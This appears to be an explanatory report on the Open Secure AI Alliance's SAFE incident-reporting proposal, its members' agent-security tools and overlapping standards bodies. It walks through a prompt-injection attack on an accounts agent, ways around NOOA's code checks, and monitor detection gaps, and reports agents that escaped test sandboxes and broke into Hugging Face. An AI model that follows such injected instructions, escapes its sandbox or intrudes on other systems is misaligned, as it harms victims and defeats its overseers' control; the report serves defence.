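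The US railway regulator copied the aviation system and had NASA run the copy, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. This suggests that the Alliance couldn't make up for a lack of industry interest by choosing a trusted custodian.

AI may be a harder case than rail. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators might need. Failures can also occur in any industry that uses AI, so the evidence is spread across many organisations. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

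### Could a plaintiff use the report?

The main objection to SAFE is that it asks companies to create evidence against themselves. TinyFish argues that the records a member keeps to help others are the same ones a plaintiff's lawyer could demand during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can request documents from the other. SAFE has no safe harbour, which is a legal rule that shields those who report a failure from some penalties or lawsuits. TinyFish quotes the drafters as writing that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights".

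There is good evidence from other industries that legal protection for reports matters. Wei and Heim list fear of liability and legal uncertainty among the most common reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately write less down, which would be especially damaging for SAFE because it depends on detailed records.

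The objection is weaker for serious incidents, because a company in the United States that expects to be sued generally has to preserve the relevant records anyway. If its agent has broken into a competitor's system, the logs could end up in court whether or not the company belongs to SAFE. Joining the exchange adds only the report to those records.

Near misses are different, because the lack of a safe harbour may discourage companies from reporting them, even though these reports would be the most useful for preventing harm. Suppose an accounts manager stops a fake invoice in May, and the company reports to SAFE that its agent nearly paid it. In July a similar invoice succeeds, and the false account number reaches a partner firm's agent, so the partner loses money too. The partner's lawyer could use the May report, which might never have existed without SAFE, to argue that the company knew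 about the danger and failed to act.

NVIDIA says security companies already share information about threats and will share information about incidents too. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to join. He said this about a week after the draft came out, when companies could support it without giving anything up.

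When companies share threat intelligence, they usually describe attacks on themselves. A bank that warns other banks about a fake invoice is reporting as a victim, but a company that reports its own agent for breaking into Hugging Face is describing harm it caused to someone else. The habit Soriano describes would help most with attacks like the fake invoice, which SAFE's conditions for reporting may not cover.

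The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a separate information-sharing agreement among leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to advanced models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This supports NVIDIA's claim that competitors can share sensitive information. But the agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, and the institute found it unclear how the companies use it in practice.

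OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 supports both sides of the argument. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion without a safe harbour, a day after making the connection. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so silence would have been risky. In the Medicare case, the Australian government heard nothing for months. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that disclosure is more reliable when the victim has noticed the break-in.

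Members of a private exchange could promise not to use one another's reports in court, but that promise wouldn't bind a regulator or a victim outside the exchange. Legislators would have to create a wider safe harbour. GovAI recommends that they test safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme.

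Such protection could harm victims. If a company could shield its logs just by attaching them to a report, Hugging Face might find it harder to prove what had happened to its own systems. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims request the original logs. This wouldn't fully answer TinyFish's objection, but it would remove the extra risk a company takes by writing a candid analysis. Near misses are the easiest place to start because nobody has suffered a loss. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished.

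### Who has a reason to join?

No company has to report to SAFE yet, not even the Alliance's own members. If the exchange opened, security vendors would have a reason to join, since they could use its findings to improve their products. Companies that use agents made by others would also benefit, because they could learn which controls had failed elsewhere before giving an agent access to their bank accounts.

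The companies with the most to report have less reason to take part. Cybersecurity Dive noted when the draft came out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had both escaped from tests and hacked other companies, don't belong to the Alliance. They already have a private channel for sharing some threats with their peers. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that managing the risks of advanced AI requires timely warnings to the right people. The forum is the developers' own industry body, so the companies accept the principle, but they may still prefer to choose who receives the warnings.

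Without them, SAFE could still collect reports from victims. Hugging Face could have described how the agents entered its systems, which credentials they took and how it shut them out, and other companies could have used that information to defend themselves. But Hugging Face couldn't have reported the June alert at OpenAI or the decision to let the activity continue, because it didn't know about either. Members of an exchange made up mostly of victims would learn a lot about how to keep agents out of their systems, but much less about why the agents tried to break in.

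Careful developers may still have a commercial reason to join. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. He was arguing for government data, which would cover everyone. A voluntary exchange could instead hurt responsible companies, because one that reported honestly might look more dangerous than a competitor that reported nothing.

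Wei and Heim find that existing databases like McGregor's lack industry support and often omit the details people need to learn from an incident. Most of the leading contributors to McGregor's database come from civil society. SAFE could do better if companies supplied their own records, so a few developers committed to doing that might help it more than a hundred members that only read the results.

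*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests holding developers to their promises by having them pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme, which they would get back in stages as they took part in good faith. The Alliance could try this without waiting for a new law, but a company reluctant to report its failures for free may be no more willing if it must first pay a deposit.

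## What code have the Alliance's members released, and how far can it be trusted?

SAFE is still a draft, but the engineer at the small firm could already download much of the Alliance's code. When NVIDIA announced the SAFE proposal on 4 August 2026, it also listed more than 30 tools, models and research projects from the Alliance's members. Many of them were public before the Alliance existed, and the Alliance doesn't appear to test any of them.

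### What counts as a contribution

Uber still publishes ADR, its system for monitoring agents, in its own repository, so it can decide which changes to accept. However, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that Uber had "handed over" the system.

When members call code a "contribution", they most often mean code they had already published. Amazon, for example, released Cedar, a language for writing access rules, in 2023 and joined the Alliance three years later. Less often, a company releases something new to coincide with an Alliance announcement. NVIDIA published its agent framework NOOA on the day of the launch and, on its developer forum, calls NOOA one of its first contributions.

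Occasionally, a company gives its code to a neutral owner. Hugging Face offered the PyTorch Foundation its Safetensors format, which stores a model's weights in a file that can't run hidden code when opened. Cisco donated Project CodeGuard to CoSAI five months before the Alliance launched. Neither project went to the Alliance.

| Tool | Listed by | Job | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE | Proves which program is making a request | Neutral owner: the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, since 2018 |
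| Safetensors | Hugging Face | Stores model weights safely | Offered to a neutral owner, the PyTorch Foundation |
| Cedar | Amazon | Decides whether a request is allowed | Already public, 2023 |
| Garak | NVIDIA | Tests models against known attacks | Already public, 2023 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates attacks on AI systems | Already public, 2024 |
| Cross App Access | Okta | Controls agents' connections to applications | Protocol already public, 2025; Okta was still developing example code in August 2026 |
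| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Isolates agents and limits their actions | Already public, March 2026 |
| ADR | Uber | Looks for attacks in agents' logs | Already public, May 2026 |
| NOOA | NVIDIA | Provides a harness for building agents | New at the launch, 27 July 2026 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Classifies unsafe content | New on the day of the SAFE announcement, 4 August 2026 |

Licences matter more than ownership to a company that only wants to run the code. NOOA, Cedar, Garak and Shieldstral use the Apache 2.0 licence and PyRIT uses MIT, both of which let a company change the code and sell products that contain it. Ownership matters when the code needs fixing. If Uber stopped maintaining ADR, the tool's users could maintain their own copy, but they couldn't appoint new maintainers for the official one.

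Some entries on the members' lists aren't open code. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* lists Microsoft's bug-hunting system MDASH as part of an "open defense stack", but *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) marks MDASH's second version as not open source. Akamai's contribution is research on attacks.

Wiz's Atlas and Visa's Vulnerability Agentic Harness are open, but they use agents to find flaws in software. This is useful work, though it does little to protect a company whose accounts agent receives a fake invoice.

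### One request through the layers

Suppose an attacker posing as a customer emails the company to dispute a bill. The accounts agent needs to read that customer's file as a normal part of its job. But the attacker has hidden instructions in the email for the agent to read every other customer's file too and send them all to an outside website.

The company could have tested the agent with Garak and PyRIT before putting it to work. Garak sends a model a large set of known attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to extract private data, and checks the answers for signs that an attack worked. PyRIT can also attack a complete application, including a company's own agent, and records the exchanges. Another Microsoft tool, RAMPART, turns a successful attack into a test that developers can repeat whenever the software changes. A clean result shows only that the agent resisted the attacks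 in the test, and this attacker may have written a new one.

When the email arrives, the harness passes it to the model and handles the model's requests. In NOOA, a developer writes the agent as a class, a standard unit of Python code. Some of the class's methods contain ordinary code that does the same thing every time. Others contain only three dots, and for these NOOA has the model work out what to do. The developer could use ordinary code for the method that reads a customer's file and have it accept one customer number at a time. That makes the agent's powers easier to review, but the model could still call the method once for every customer.

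The agent runs inside OpenShell, which keeps each agent's session separate and checks permissions before any action. NVIDIA compares this to browser tabs. NVIDIA also offers NemoClaw, a ready-made set-up that adds a policy for outgoing connections. If the policy allows connections to the customer database but not to the attacker's website, the agent can't send the files to that website.

The database must then verify which program is making the request. SPIRE checks which program is running and gives it a short-lived digital certificate. The SPIFFE standard defines the identity in that certificate. Together they can stop another program from posing as the accounts agent. With Okta's Cross App Access, the company's identity provider (the system employees use to log in) decides whether the agent may connect to the database on an employee's behalf, so an employee can't give the agent access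 that the company hasn't approved.

None of this determines which files the agent may read. The hidden instruction has reached the real accounts agent, which has a valid certificate and an approved connection. Cedar can help because its rules specify who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. One rule might let the accounts agent read a customer's file only while that customer has an open billing dispute. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so it would allow the first request and reject the rest. It doesn't take the email as input, so the hidden instruction can't override its rules.

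The company still has to write that rule. If the rule simply lets the accounts agent read customer files, Cedar will allow every request to read them.

Finally, ADR could detect from the agent's logs that a question about one bill led to hundreds of file requests. The logs could also help an investigator trace those requests back to the email. However, Uber's *ADR Sensor* reads the log formats of particular products, many of them coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, so an accounts agent built with NOOA would probably need an adapter.

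The company would have to connect most of these layers itself. NVIDIA describes only a few links between members' tools. Okta is showing how agents inside OpenShell can use Cross App Access, and Cisco's DefenseClaw adds further controls on top of OpenShell. If one layer fails, another may still limit the damage. For example, a loose Cedar rule would expose the files to the agent, but OpenShell could still stop them from leaving the company.

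### Why NOOA can't contain an agent

A NOOA agent can act by writing and running Python code. NOOA first inspects the code and rejects some dangerous functions, such as those that turn text into new commands. NVIDIA warns in the software's documentation that these checks are "not a containment boundary".

The checks catch common mistakes and prevent code from freezing the program, but Python has too many ways around them. The ordinary command for opening a file can reach any file the program has permission to read. Another command loads extra code directly from disk. Python programs can also examine and use their own internal parts, which provides more ways around the checks.

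This means the accounts agent doesn't have to use the developer's method for reading one file at a time. If a backup of the customer database is on the same machine, the model could write code that opens the backup directly. Cedar wouldn't block this, because the code would never send the database a request.

The operating system has to contain NOOA agents. NVIDIA tells users to run them inside a container, a virtual machine or OpenShell, away from their main files. CoSAI is stricter in its advice on the Model Context Protocol and doesn't count an ordinary container as a strong sandbox for code written by a model. A company with sensitive customer files should follow CoSAI's advice and add stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine.

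Even a strong sandbox usually needs some openings. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped theirs through a flaw in Artifactory. The accounts agent needs a connection to the customer database, so its sandbox also depends on the database's security.

NVIDIA describes NOOA as "research software" and tells users to expect rough edges. But on the day of the launch, the Linux Foundation wrote that NVIDIA was providing it "for general use". NVIDIA's description is safer to rely on for a company that plans to give an agent access to customer files.

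NOOA records every model call and every piece of code by default, which fits NVIDIA's claim that it makes agents easier to audit. But if the program for viewing those records isn't running, NOOA turns recording off without a warning. This may not matter to a developer trying out an agent on a laptop, but it may leave an investigator without records after a break-in.

NOOA also has an optional long-term memory, which the agent writes. Before each turn, the harness searches the memory for anything related to recent events and adds it to what the model sees. Memory poisoning attacks exploit this kind of feature. In Furgale and colleagues' design, the whole memory is in one file that people can inspect, which would help someone find a false entry afterwards.

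### What NVIDIA's tests measure

Furgale and colleagues first tested whether models could use NOOA. They ran 88 short tests five times on each of ten models, and the models passed 4,309 of the 4,400 runs, or 97.9%. The six larger models passed 99.2% and the four smaller ones 96.0%.

They then tested NOOA agents on software and command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, an agent using GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 82.2%. Two other open harnesses, OpenCode and PI, solved 78.6% and 78.2% with the same model and setting. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, NOOA solved 73.0% at that setting, less than PI's 75.3%.

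NOOA also solved 86.8% of the tasks on CyberGym, where an agent has to find a security flaw in a program and trigger it to prove it exists. This score measures skill at attacking other software, not NOOA's own security. None of these tests measured how often a NOOA agent follows instructions hidden in an email, or whether its code can escape from a sandbox. A harness that helps a model finish more tasks might also make it better at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

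In the software and command-line tests, a NOOA agent had to submit a structured report with its evidence and a command for checking the result before it could declare success. OpenCode has no such rule, and 77% of its failed Terminal-Bench attempts with GPT-5.5 ended within ten steps. An accounts agent that had to attach evidence to each finished task would be easier to supervise, although it could attach an attacker's fake invoice as evidence.

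### What Uber learned from watching its agents

ADR has the most detailed published evidence about security of any tool in the table. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *ADR* that Uber built the tool because older security software could detect an agent writing a file but not the prompt or reasoning that led to it. ADR's sensor gathers prompts, reasoning and tool calls from logs on employees' computers. One model makes a quick first check, and a second investigates anything suspicious and can look up the source code of the agent's tools, known attack methods and company policies.

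Li and colleagues tested ADR on 302 tasks based largely on Uber's experience, 42 of which contained an attack. ADR caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. The best of three rival systems caught 17 and raised 34 false alarms. Uber designed the test and adapted the rivals' code to run on it, which gave ADR an advantage.

AgentDojo, a public test created by other researchers, offers a fairer comparison. ADR caught all 38 attacks there, with three false alarms among 55 harmless tasks. However, AgentDojo covers only prompt injection. In Uber's broader test, ADR caught just one of five attacks in which an agent misused its permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the weakness is serious, and the accounts agent reading every customer's file would be an example of such misuse.

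ADR also raised false alarms in daily use, though it had raised none on the benchmark. Uber's analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The other 17% were correct but harmless detections, mostly of Uber's own security testers. Li and colleagues explain that many of the false alarms were complicated sessions that ADR referred out of caution. That is a reasonable way to run a monitor, but other companies should expect false alarms too. The analysts reviewed only the sessions ADR had flagged, so their figures don't measure how many attacks it missed.

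ADR can also detect an attack too late. Its sensor runs once an hour, so the attacker could have the customer files before ADR picks up the first request. Uber had this problem with passwords and other credentials. ADR found hundreds that employees' agents had exposed outside the company, often too late to prevent the exposure. Uber then added a simple filter that scans prompts before they reach the agent and can block those containing credentials. Of the 212 credentials the filter flagged, 206 (97.2%) were real. The number of credentials it missed is not reported.

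The most widely quoted figure is the number of agent sessions ADR handles a day, and sources differ on it. NVIDIA says ADR supports more than 200,000 sessions a day across 30,000 endpoints, meaning employees' computers and similar devices. Li and colleagues give more than 10,000 sessions a day on about 7,200 machines. *ADR*, a set of conference slides by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), dates the lower figure to October 2025 and the higher one to 2026. State of AI's *Uber Open-Sources The Security System It Built* quotes Uber's chief technology officer as giving a third figure, more than 50,000 sessions a day.

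Rapid growth probably explains most of the difference. Even the smallest of these figures is a scale that few companies could match in a test, which is good evidence that ADR can handle the load. But a session count doesn't measure how many attacks ADR caught, and Uber's published detection results come from the period when ADR was handling far fewer sessions.

The public version of ADR includes the sensor, the detector and the benchmark, but not the Explorer, a program that generates new attacks so that Uber can fix the detector's weaknesses before criminals find them. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the quick check and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the investigation, and Uber asks for access keys from both companies in its installation instructions.

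That is awkward for the Alliance, whose founders argued that defenders need models they can run themselves. With the standard set-up, the accounts agent's logs, which may contain customers' details, would go to two outside providers. The providers' safety filters might also block some of the attack text, as they did when Hugging Face tried to investigate its own break-in. The code is open, so a company could replace those models with open-weight ones, but it would have to retest the detector because Uber's results came from the original pair.

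### CrowdStrike's 96 percent

CrowdStrike's figure has much less published detail behind it. NVIDIA reports that CrowdStrike is adapting Nemotron Nano, a small open-weight model, to turn analysts' plain-language questions into database queries. In the customer file case, an analyst could ask which files the accounts agent had opened since noon, and the model would write a query to search the logs. NVIDIA says the model reached 96% accuracy in "internal testing".

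NVIDIA doesn't give the number of questions or explain what counted as accurate, which matters because a query could run without errors and still search the wrong day. CrowdStrike describes training on millions of queries written by its security staff, along with artificial examples. But its account concerns a larger model, Llama Nemotron Super 49B, so it doesn't supply the missing details of the test on Nano.

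Even if the 96% is right, it measures only translation, not whether analysts find more attacks or what happens when the other 4% of queries mislead them. Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the test, because the queries are for Falcon, CrowdStrike's commercial product, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't say that CrowdStrike has released the adapted model.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* covers a task closer to actual defence, deciding which security alerts are real. CrowdStrike found that training a small Nemotron model to reason through alerts made its decisions more accurate and let the company close more harmless alerts automatically. The model also writes out its reasons, so an analyst can check them. Like the 96% figure, these results come from a company's report on its own system.

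### Does anyone check the list?

The Open Secure AI Alliance invites members to contribute tools to its "shared defense stack", but its website describes no review, minimum standard or certificate for them. The only repository the website links to holds the Alliance's requests for comments. A tool's listing therefore shows little more than that a member offered it.

The Linux Foundation took over the Alliance in September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, expects the move to make companies more willing to contribute code, but it doesn't make NVIDIA's or Uber's code any safer.

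SAFE might eventually help if it publishes the reusable tests the Linux Foundation has suggested, because an outsider could then run the same test on OpenShell and a competing sandbox. But those tests would depend on incident reports that nobody has started collecting yet, and the proposal doesn't promise a review of members' tools.

Some members check their own work. NVIDIA scans its agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks, for prompt injection and poisoned tools, then signs them so that users can tell whether anyone has altered them since. A signature can't show that the original was safe. However, NVIDIA published version 0.0.12 of NOOA on PyPI, the main public store for Python software, without the provenance records that would let users verify how it built the files.

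Nobody appears to have published an independent security test of NOOA, OpenShell or ADR by December 2026. Uber's paper went through review for the MLSys conference, and some of its authors are at MIT and Oxford. But it is Uber's account of its own system, and some of the MIT and Oxford authors did the work as Uber interns.

NVIDIA has made it easier for outsiders to check NOOA. Its *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* invites others to reproduce and challenge its results, and NVIDIA has released the code and data they would need. In Classmethod's *I tried NVIDIA's new agent framework NOOA with a local LLM*, a developer describes running NOOA on a local model. This shows that outsiders can use the software, but using it is very different from trying to break it.

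The Linux Foundation already hosts a better model, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which requires an independent security audit before granting a project its highest maturity level. SPIFFE and SPIRE reached that level in 2022. An audit doesn't guarantee that they are free of flaws, but it gives the engineer a report by someone other than the developers. She has no equivalent for NOOA, so before her firm gives a NOOA agent access to its customer files, she would have to test it by attacking it herself, perhaps with PyRIT.

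## How do the initiatives divide the work, and does anyone keep them consistent?

Three more hosts publish open work on agent security. The Cloud Security Alliance writes controls that auditors can check. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) looks after the open source software that agents, like most programs, depend on. The Agentic AI Foundation owns some of the protocols that connect agents to their tools. Nobody assigned these roles, which overlap with one another and with the work of OWASP and CoSAI. On 21 April 2026, eight organisations agreed in Washington to coordinate through a group called MOSAIC, but by December the group had published very little that a company could use.

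### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that began with the security of cloud computing. In its *AI Safety Working Group*, people from industry, government, universities and civil society write guidance that anyone can read for free. Two of the Alliance's staff analysts lead the group with several co-chairs. Companies can also ask the sales department about becoming "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors", but the Alliance doesn't say whether ambassadors get more influence over the guidance than other participants.

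Ken Huang, one of the co-chairs, introduced MAESTRO on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog in February 2025. MAESTRO is a threat model, a method for working out what could go wrong with a system before anyone attacks it. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the "agent ecosystem", where agents interact with users, businesses and other agents.

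The engineer at the small firm would list the threats to her accounts agent in each layer and ask how a problem in one layer could spread to another. For example, a fake invoice containing a hidden instruction enters through the data layer, and the agent framework turns that instruction into a request to make a payment. Such a path is harder to see in a plain list of risks.

The Open Secure AI Alliance also lists seven layers, but they differ from MAESTRO's. Its fifth layer is enforcement at the affected system, while MAESTRO's is evaluation and observability, so two companies discussing "layer five" could easily misunderstand each other.

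MAESTRO helps a company find threats, and the AI Controls Matrix lists what to do about them. The Cloud Security Alliance released the Matrix in July 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, such as identity management, logging and model security. The Matrix also shows who is responsible for each control, such as the model's provider or the company that builds the application. This helps when four suppliers each provide part of an accounts agent and might each assume that another is checking the payments.

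The engineer's firm may find 243 objectives far too many. They suit a large company that has to satisfy an auditor, and the Cloud Security Alliance has built a certification scheme, STAR for AI, to go with them. The Alliance now presents both the objectives and the scheme as work of its CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit that also offers a credential for individuals and a service that scans models and agents. An organization that certifies companies against its own framework has some reason to keep that framework distinct from others.

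### OpenSSF's guidance and tools

OpenSSF has working groups under its board and technical council, and one of these groups covers AI and machine learning. In 2025 that group released a tool for signing a model's files, so that a company can check whether anyone has altered the model since its developer published it.

Most of OpenSSF's recent AI guidance is for people who write or maintain software. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026) describes a free book on handling AI-generated contributions and using AI to improve security. In November, OpenSSF (2026) added a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It also supported a survey in which 58% of teams said they ship code faster than they can review it for security.

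That figure is a good reason to supervise coding agents more closely, but little of this material would help the engineer stop an accounts agent from following instructions in a stranger's email.

### How a security change gets into the Model Context Protocol

OWASP and CoSAI can only advise developers. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts software and protocols that developers build into their products, so a change to one of them can affect many agents at once. Its first projects were the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent program goose, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. It has since added others, including A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate with one another.

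DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* names the foundation's eight Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a seat on the technical committee, which reviews projects that want to join. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who chairs the governing board and works for Amazon, counted 146 members in February. The technical committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch. Members at every level can join the foundation's seven working groups, including one on security and privacy and one on identity and trust.

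The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has its own rules, and companies can't buy a role in it. Technical roles go to individuals, with "no seats reserved for specific companies". Maintainers look after particular areas, and above them six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers steer the specification. The Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and can veto any decision. None of these roles has a fixed term. One of the Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra, works for Anthropic, which created the protocol.

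Suppose the engineer wants MCP to let a bank server mark a tool as needing confirmation by a separate route, such as a phone call, before an application can use it. This would be a new feature, so the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document that describes a change and the reasons for it.

Anyone with a proposal must first persuade a working group to sponsor it, either on the project's Discord server or at a meeting. Proposals outside the priorities on the project's roadmap wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The proposer must also build a prototype that reviewers can run. The proposal has to explain its effects on security and record the objections people have raised.

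Anyone can develop a proposal in public before it has a sponsor, but the Core Maintainers close it if it still has none after 180 days. It is revived if it later finds a sponsor. This is stricter than the process the Model Context Protocol (2025) project introduced in July 2025, in which an author began by posting a GitHub issue and maintainers looked through the proposals for ones to sponsor.

Once a proposal is ready, the Core Maintainers accept it, reject it or return it with comments. After acceptance, the author still has to write the specification text and complete a working example. If the change affects how products behave, someone must also write a conformance test, which checks whether a product follows the new rule. An accompanying file must list the check for each "must" and "should" in the proposal, or the reason there is none.

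The test requirement means that the engineer's rule would come with a way to check whether a product follows it. Neither OWASP nor CoSAI requires anything like this before it publishes advice. But proposals that only recommend ways to harden software don't need a test. A proposal can also become final before the project's official software kits support it, so an agent on sale the next day might still pay without waiting for the call.

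The Model Context Protocol project's index of proposals lists several security changes as final. SEP-990 lets a company's own login system control what its agents may connect to. SEP-1024 sets requirements for applications that install MCP servers on a user's computer. SEP-1036, the closest to the engineer's idea, lets a server send the user to a separate web page for a sensitive step, so that the agent never handles it.

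SEP-991 addresses a problem created by MCP's design. Developers normally register an application with a service before the two connect, which gives the service some reason to trust it. MCP lets applications and servers connect with no prior relationship, and Nalley explains that attackers can exploit this by tricking users into granting access. SEP-991 has an application identify itself by pointing to a document at a web address. The service can then tell which application is connecting, but it still has to decide whether to trust it.

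New versions can also leave other groups' advice out of date. MCP's release of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless, so a server no longer relies on a continuing session to remember earlier requests. The Agentic AI Foundation published a guide to the new security work this creates, such as protecting the information that now travels with each request. CoSAI had approved its MCP paper six months earlier. OWASP's volunteers have written their own guide to MCP servers, listed in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Secure AI Adoption and Governance*. A developer who wants to secure one server therefore has to consult guidance from three groups and check which version of the protocol each was written for.

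### Using AI to repair other software

A separate group of projects uses AI to find or fix flaws in open source software, whether or not an agent runs it. The maintainers need the help. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

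IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell in May 2026 for the open source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open source software, announced Athena in mid-June. Chainguard's head of security told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. The Linux Foundation followed with Akrites at the end of June.

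The patches from the three projects would not stop the fake invoice attack, because the payment tool has no bug to fix. It makes the payment exactly as the agent instructs, so a company that installed every patch could still lose the money.

The two kinds of work overlap in the software around the model. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through ordinary flaws in Artifactory, which a flaw-hunting project could have found and fixed first.

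They overlap because a system that hunts for flaws is often an agent too, and is dangerous if it escapes its controls. The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of the ability to find flaws. OpenSSF has accepted OSS-CRS, which finds and patches vulnerabilities automatically, as an early-stage project. The Cloud Security Alliance's working group has published an Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard for automated systems that attack a company's software with permission. Anyone who runs such a system needs the advice on sandboxes and permissions as much as the company with the accounts agent does.

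### Three accounts of tool misuse

The overlap is easiest to judge by looking at a single problem, such as the accounts agent that obeys a hidden instruction to read every customer's file. The agent uses a tool it is authorised to use and breaks no access rule.

| | OWASP | CoSAI | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | No single name; the case falls under poor access control, no boundary between data and instructions, and misplaced trust | Agent tool misuse, in MAESTRO |
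| How it sorts threats | By type of risk | By weakness in the connection between agent and tool | By layer of the system |
| Main controls | Minimum permissions, limits on how often an agent can use a tool, human confirmation of high-impact actions, a separate check before each use | Narrow tools, minimum permissions, sandboxes, no reliance on the model for security checks | Layered defences, monitoring and adversarial testing in MAESTRO; detailed controls in the Matrix |

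All three agree on the main point, which is that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model and other software should limit the damage. A company that followed any of them carefully would give the accounts agent fewer powers than it probably has now.

OWASP and MAESTRO define tool misuse differently. OWASP includes cases with no attacker, such as an agent misreading a vague request and opening every file by mistake, while MAESTRO defines it as the result of somebody manipulating the agent. If two companies had the same accident, one using OWASP's list and the other using MAESTRO, only the first would record it as tool misuse, and a count of such incidents across companies would be wrong. CoSAI's categories make counting even harder because the same event fits three of them.

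OWASP's and CoSAI's advice on human approval differs mostly in emphasis. OWASP asks for confirmation of high-impact actions, and CoSAI also recommends approvals but is more concerned about reviewers getting tired. Both would accept a rule that reserves approvals for serious cases. That rule wouldn't require approval to open one customer's file, but an agent does harm if it opens hundreds, and even a person who approved each request separately might never notice. OWASP's limit on how often an agent can use a tool would help here, so a company that had read only CoSAI's paper would benefit from adding it.

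All three advise the engineer to allow only necessary access, but she has to work out which access is necessary, and that is the answer a company most needs. The Cedar rule that opens a customer's file only while that customer has a billing dispute would stop this attack, but no general list could have supplied it, because it depends on how her firm handles bills. The host organisations could publish worked examples for common jobs such as accounts, customer support and coding, which would probably help small firms more than another set of categories.

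### What MOSAIC agreed to do

The idea for MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) came from the OWASP AI Exchange, which is separate from OWASP's GenAI Security Project but also writes about AI threats and controls. The *AI Exchange Charter* already includes alignment with international standards in the project's purpose. The Exchange organised an invitation-only forum with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Rob van der Veer, the Exchange's founder, led the session.

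MOSAIC lists eight founding participants:

- Berryville Institute of Machine Learning
- Center for Internet Security
- Cloud Security Alliance
- Coalition for Secure AI
- National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- OWASP AI Exchange
- OWASP GenAI Security Project
- SANS Institute

Two of the eight belong to OWASP, which shows that duplication can arise within one host organization. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) lists seven because it counts OWASP once. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which didn't yet exist, isn't on the list, and neither is the Agentic AI Foundation.

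The participants agreed to coordinate through GitHub, stay fully independent and avoid setting up more committees. They planned shared definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and a standard form for each initiative to describe its scope and plans. Van der Veer said the job was "not to build another framework" but to connect existing ones. The founders don't all describe the job that way. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) promised that the group would publish best practices and that working groups would begin immediately.

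MOSAIC is only partly open. Its material is under the MIT licence, and OWASP's *MOSAIC*, the project's GitHub page, allows anyone to join discussions and make suggestions. Membership is limited to "mature" initiatives that work on AI security, so the engineer could point out that two guides contradict each other but couldn't become a member. MOSAIC also couldn't make either guide's host change its text.

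In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), a message to the foundation's board on 7 May, van der Veer asked for quick approval of the coordination project's GitHub repository because he didn't want another participant to start one first. He called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". He wrote that MOSAIC would at worst be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, with some issues to settle, and at best would let many organisations speak with one voice.

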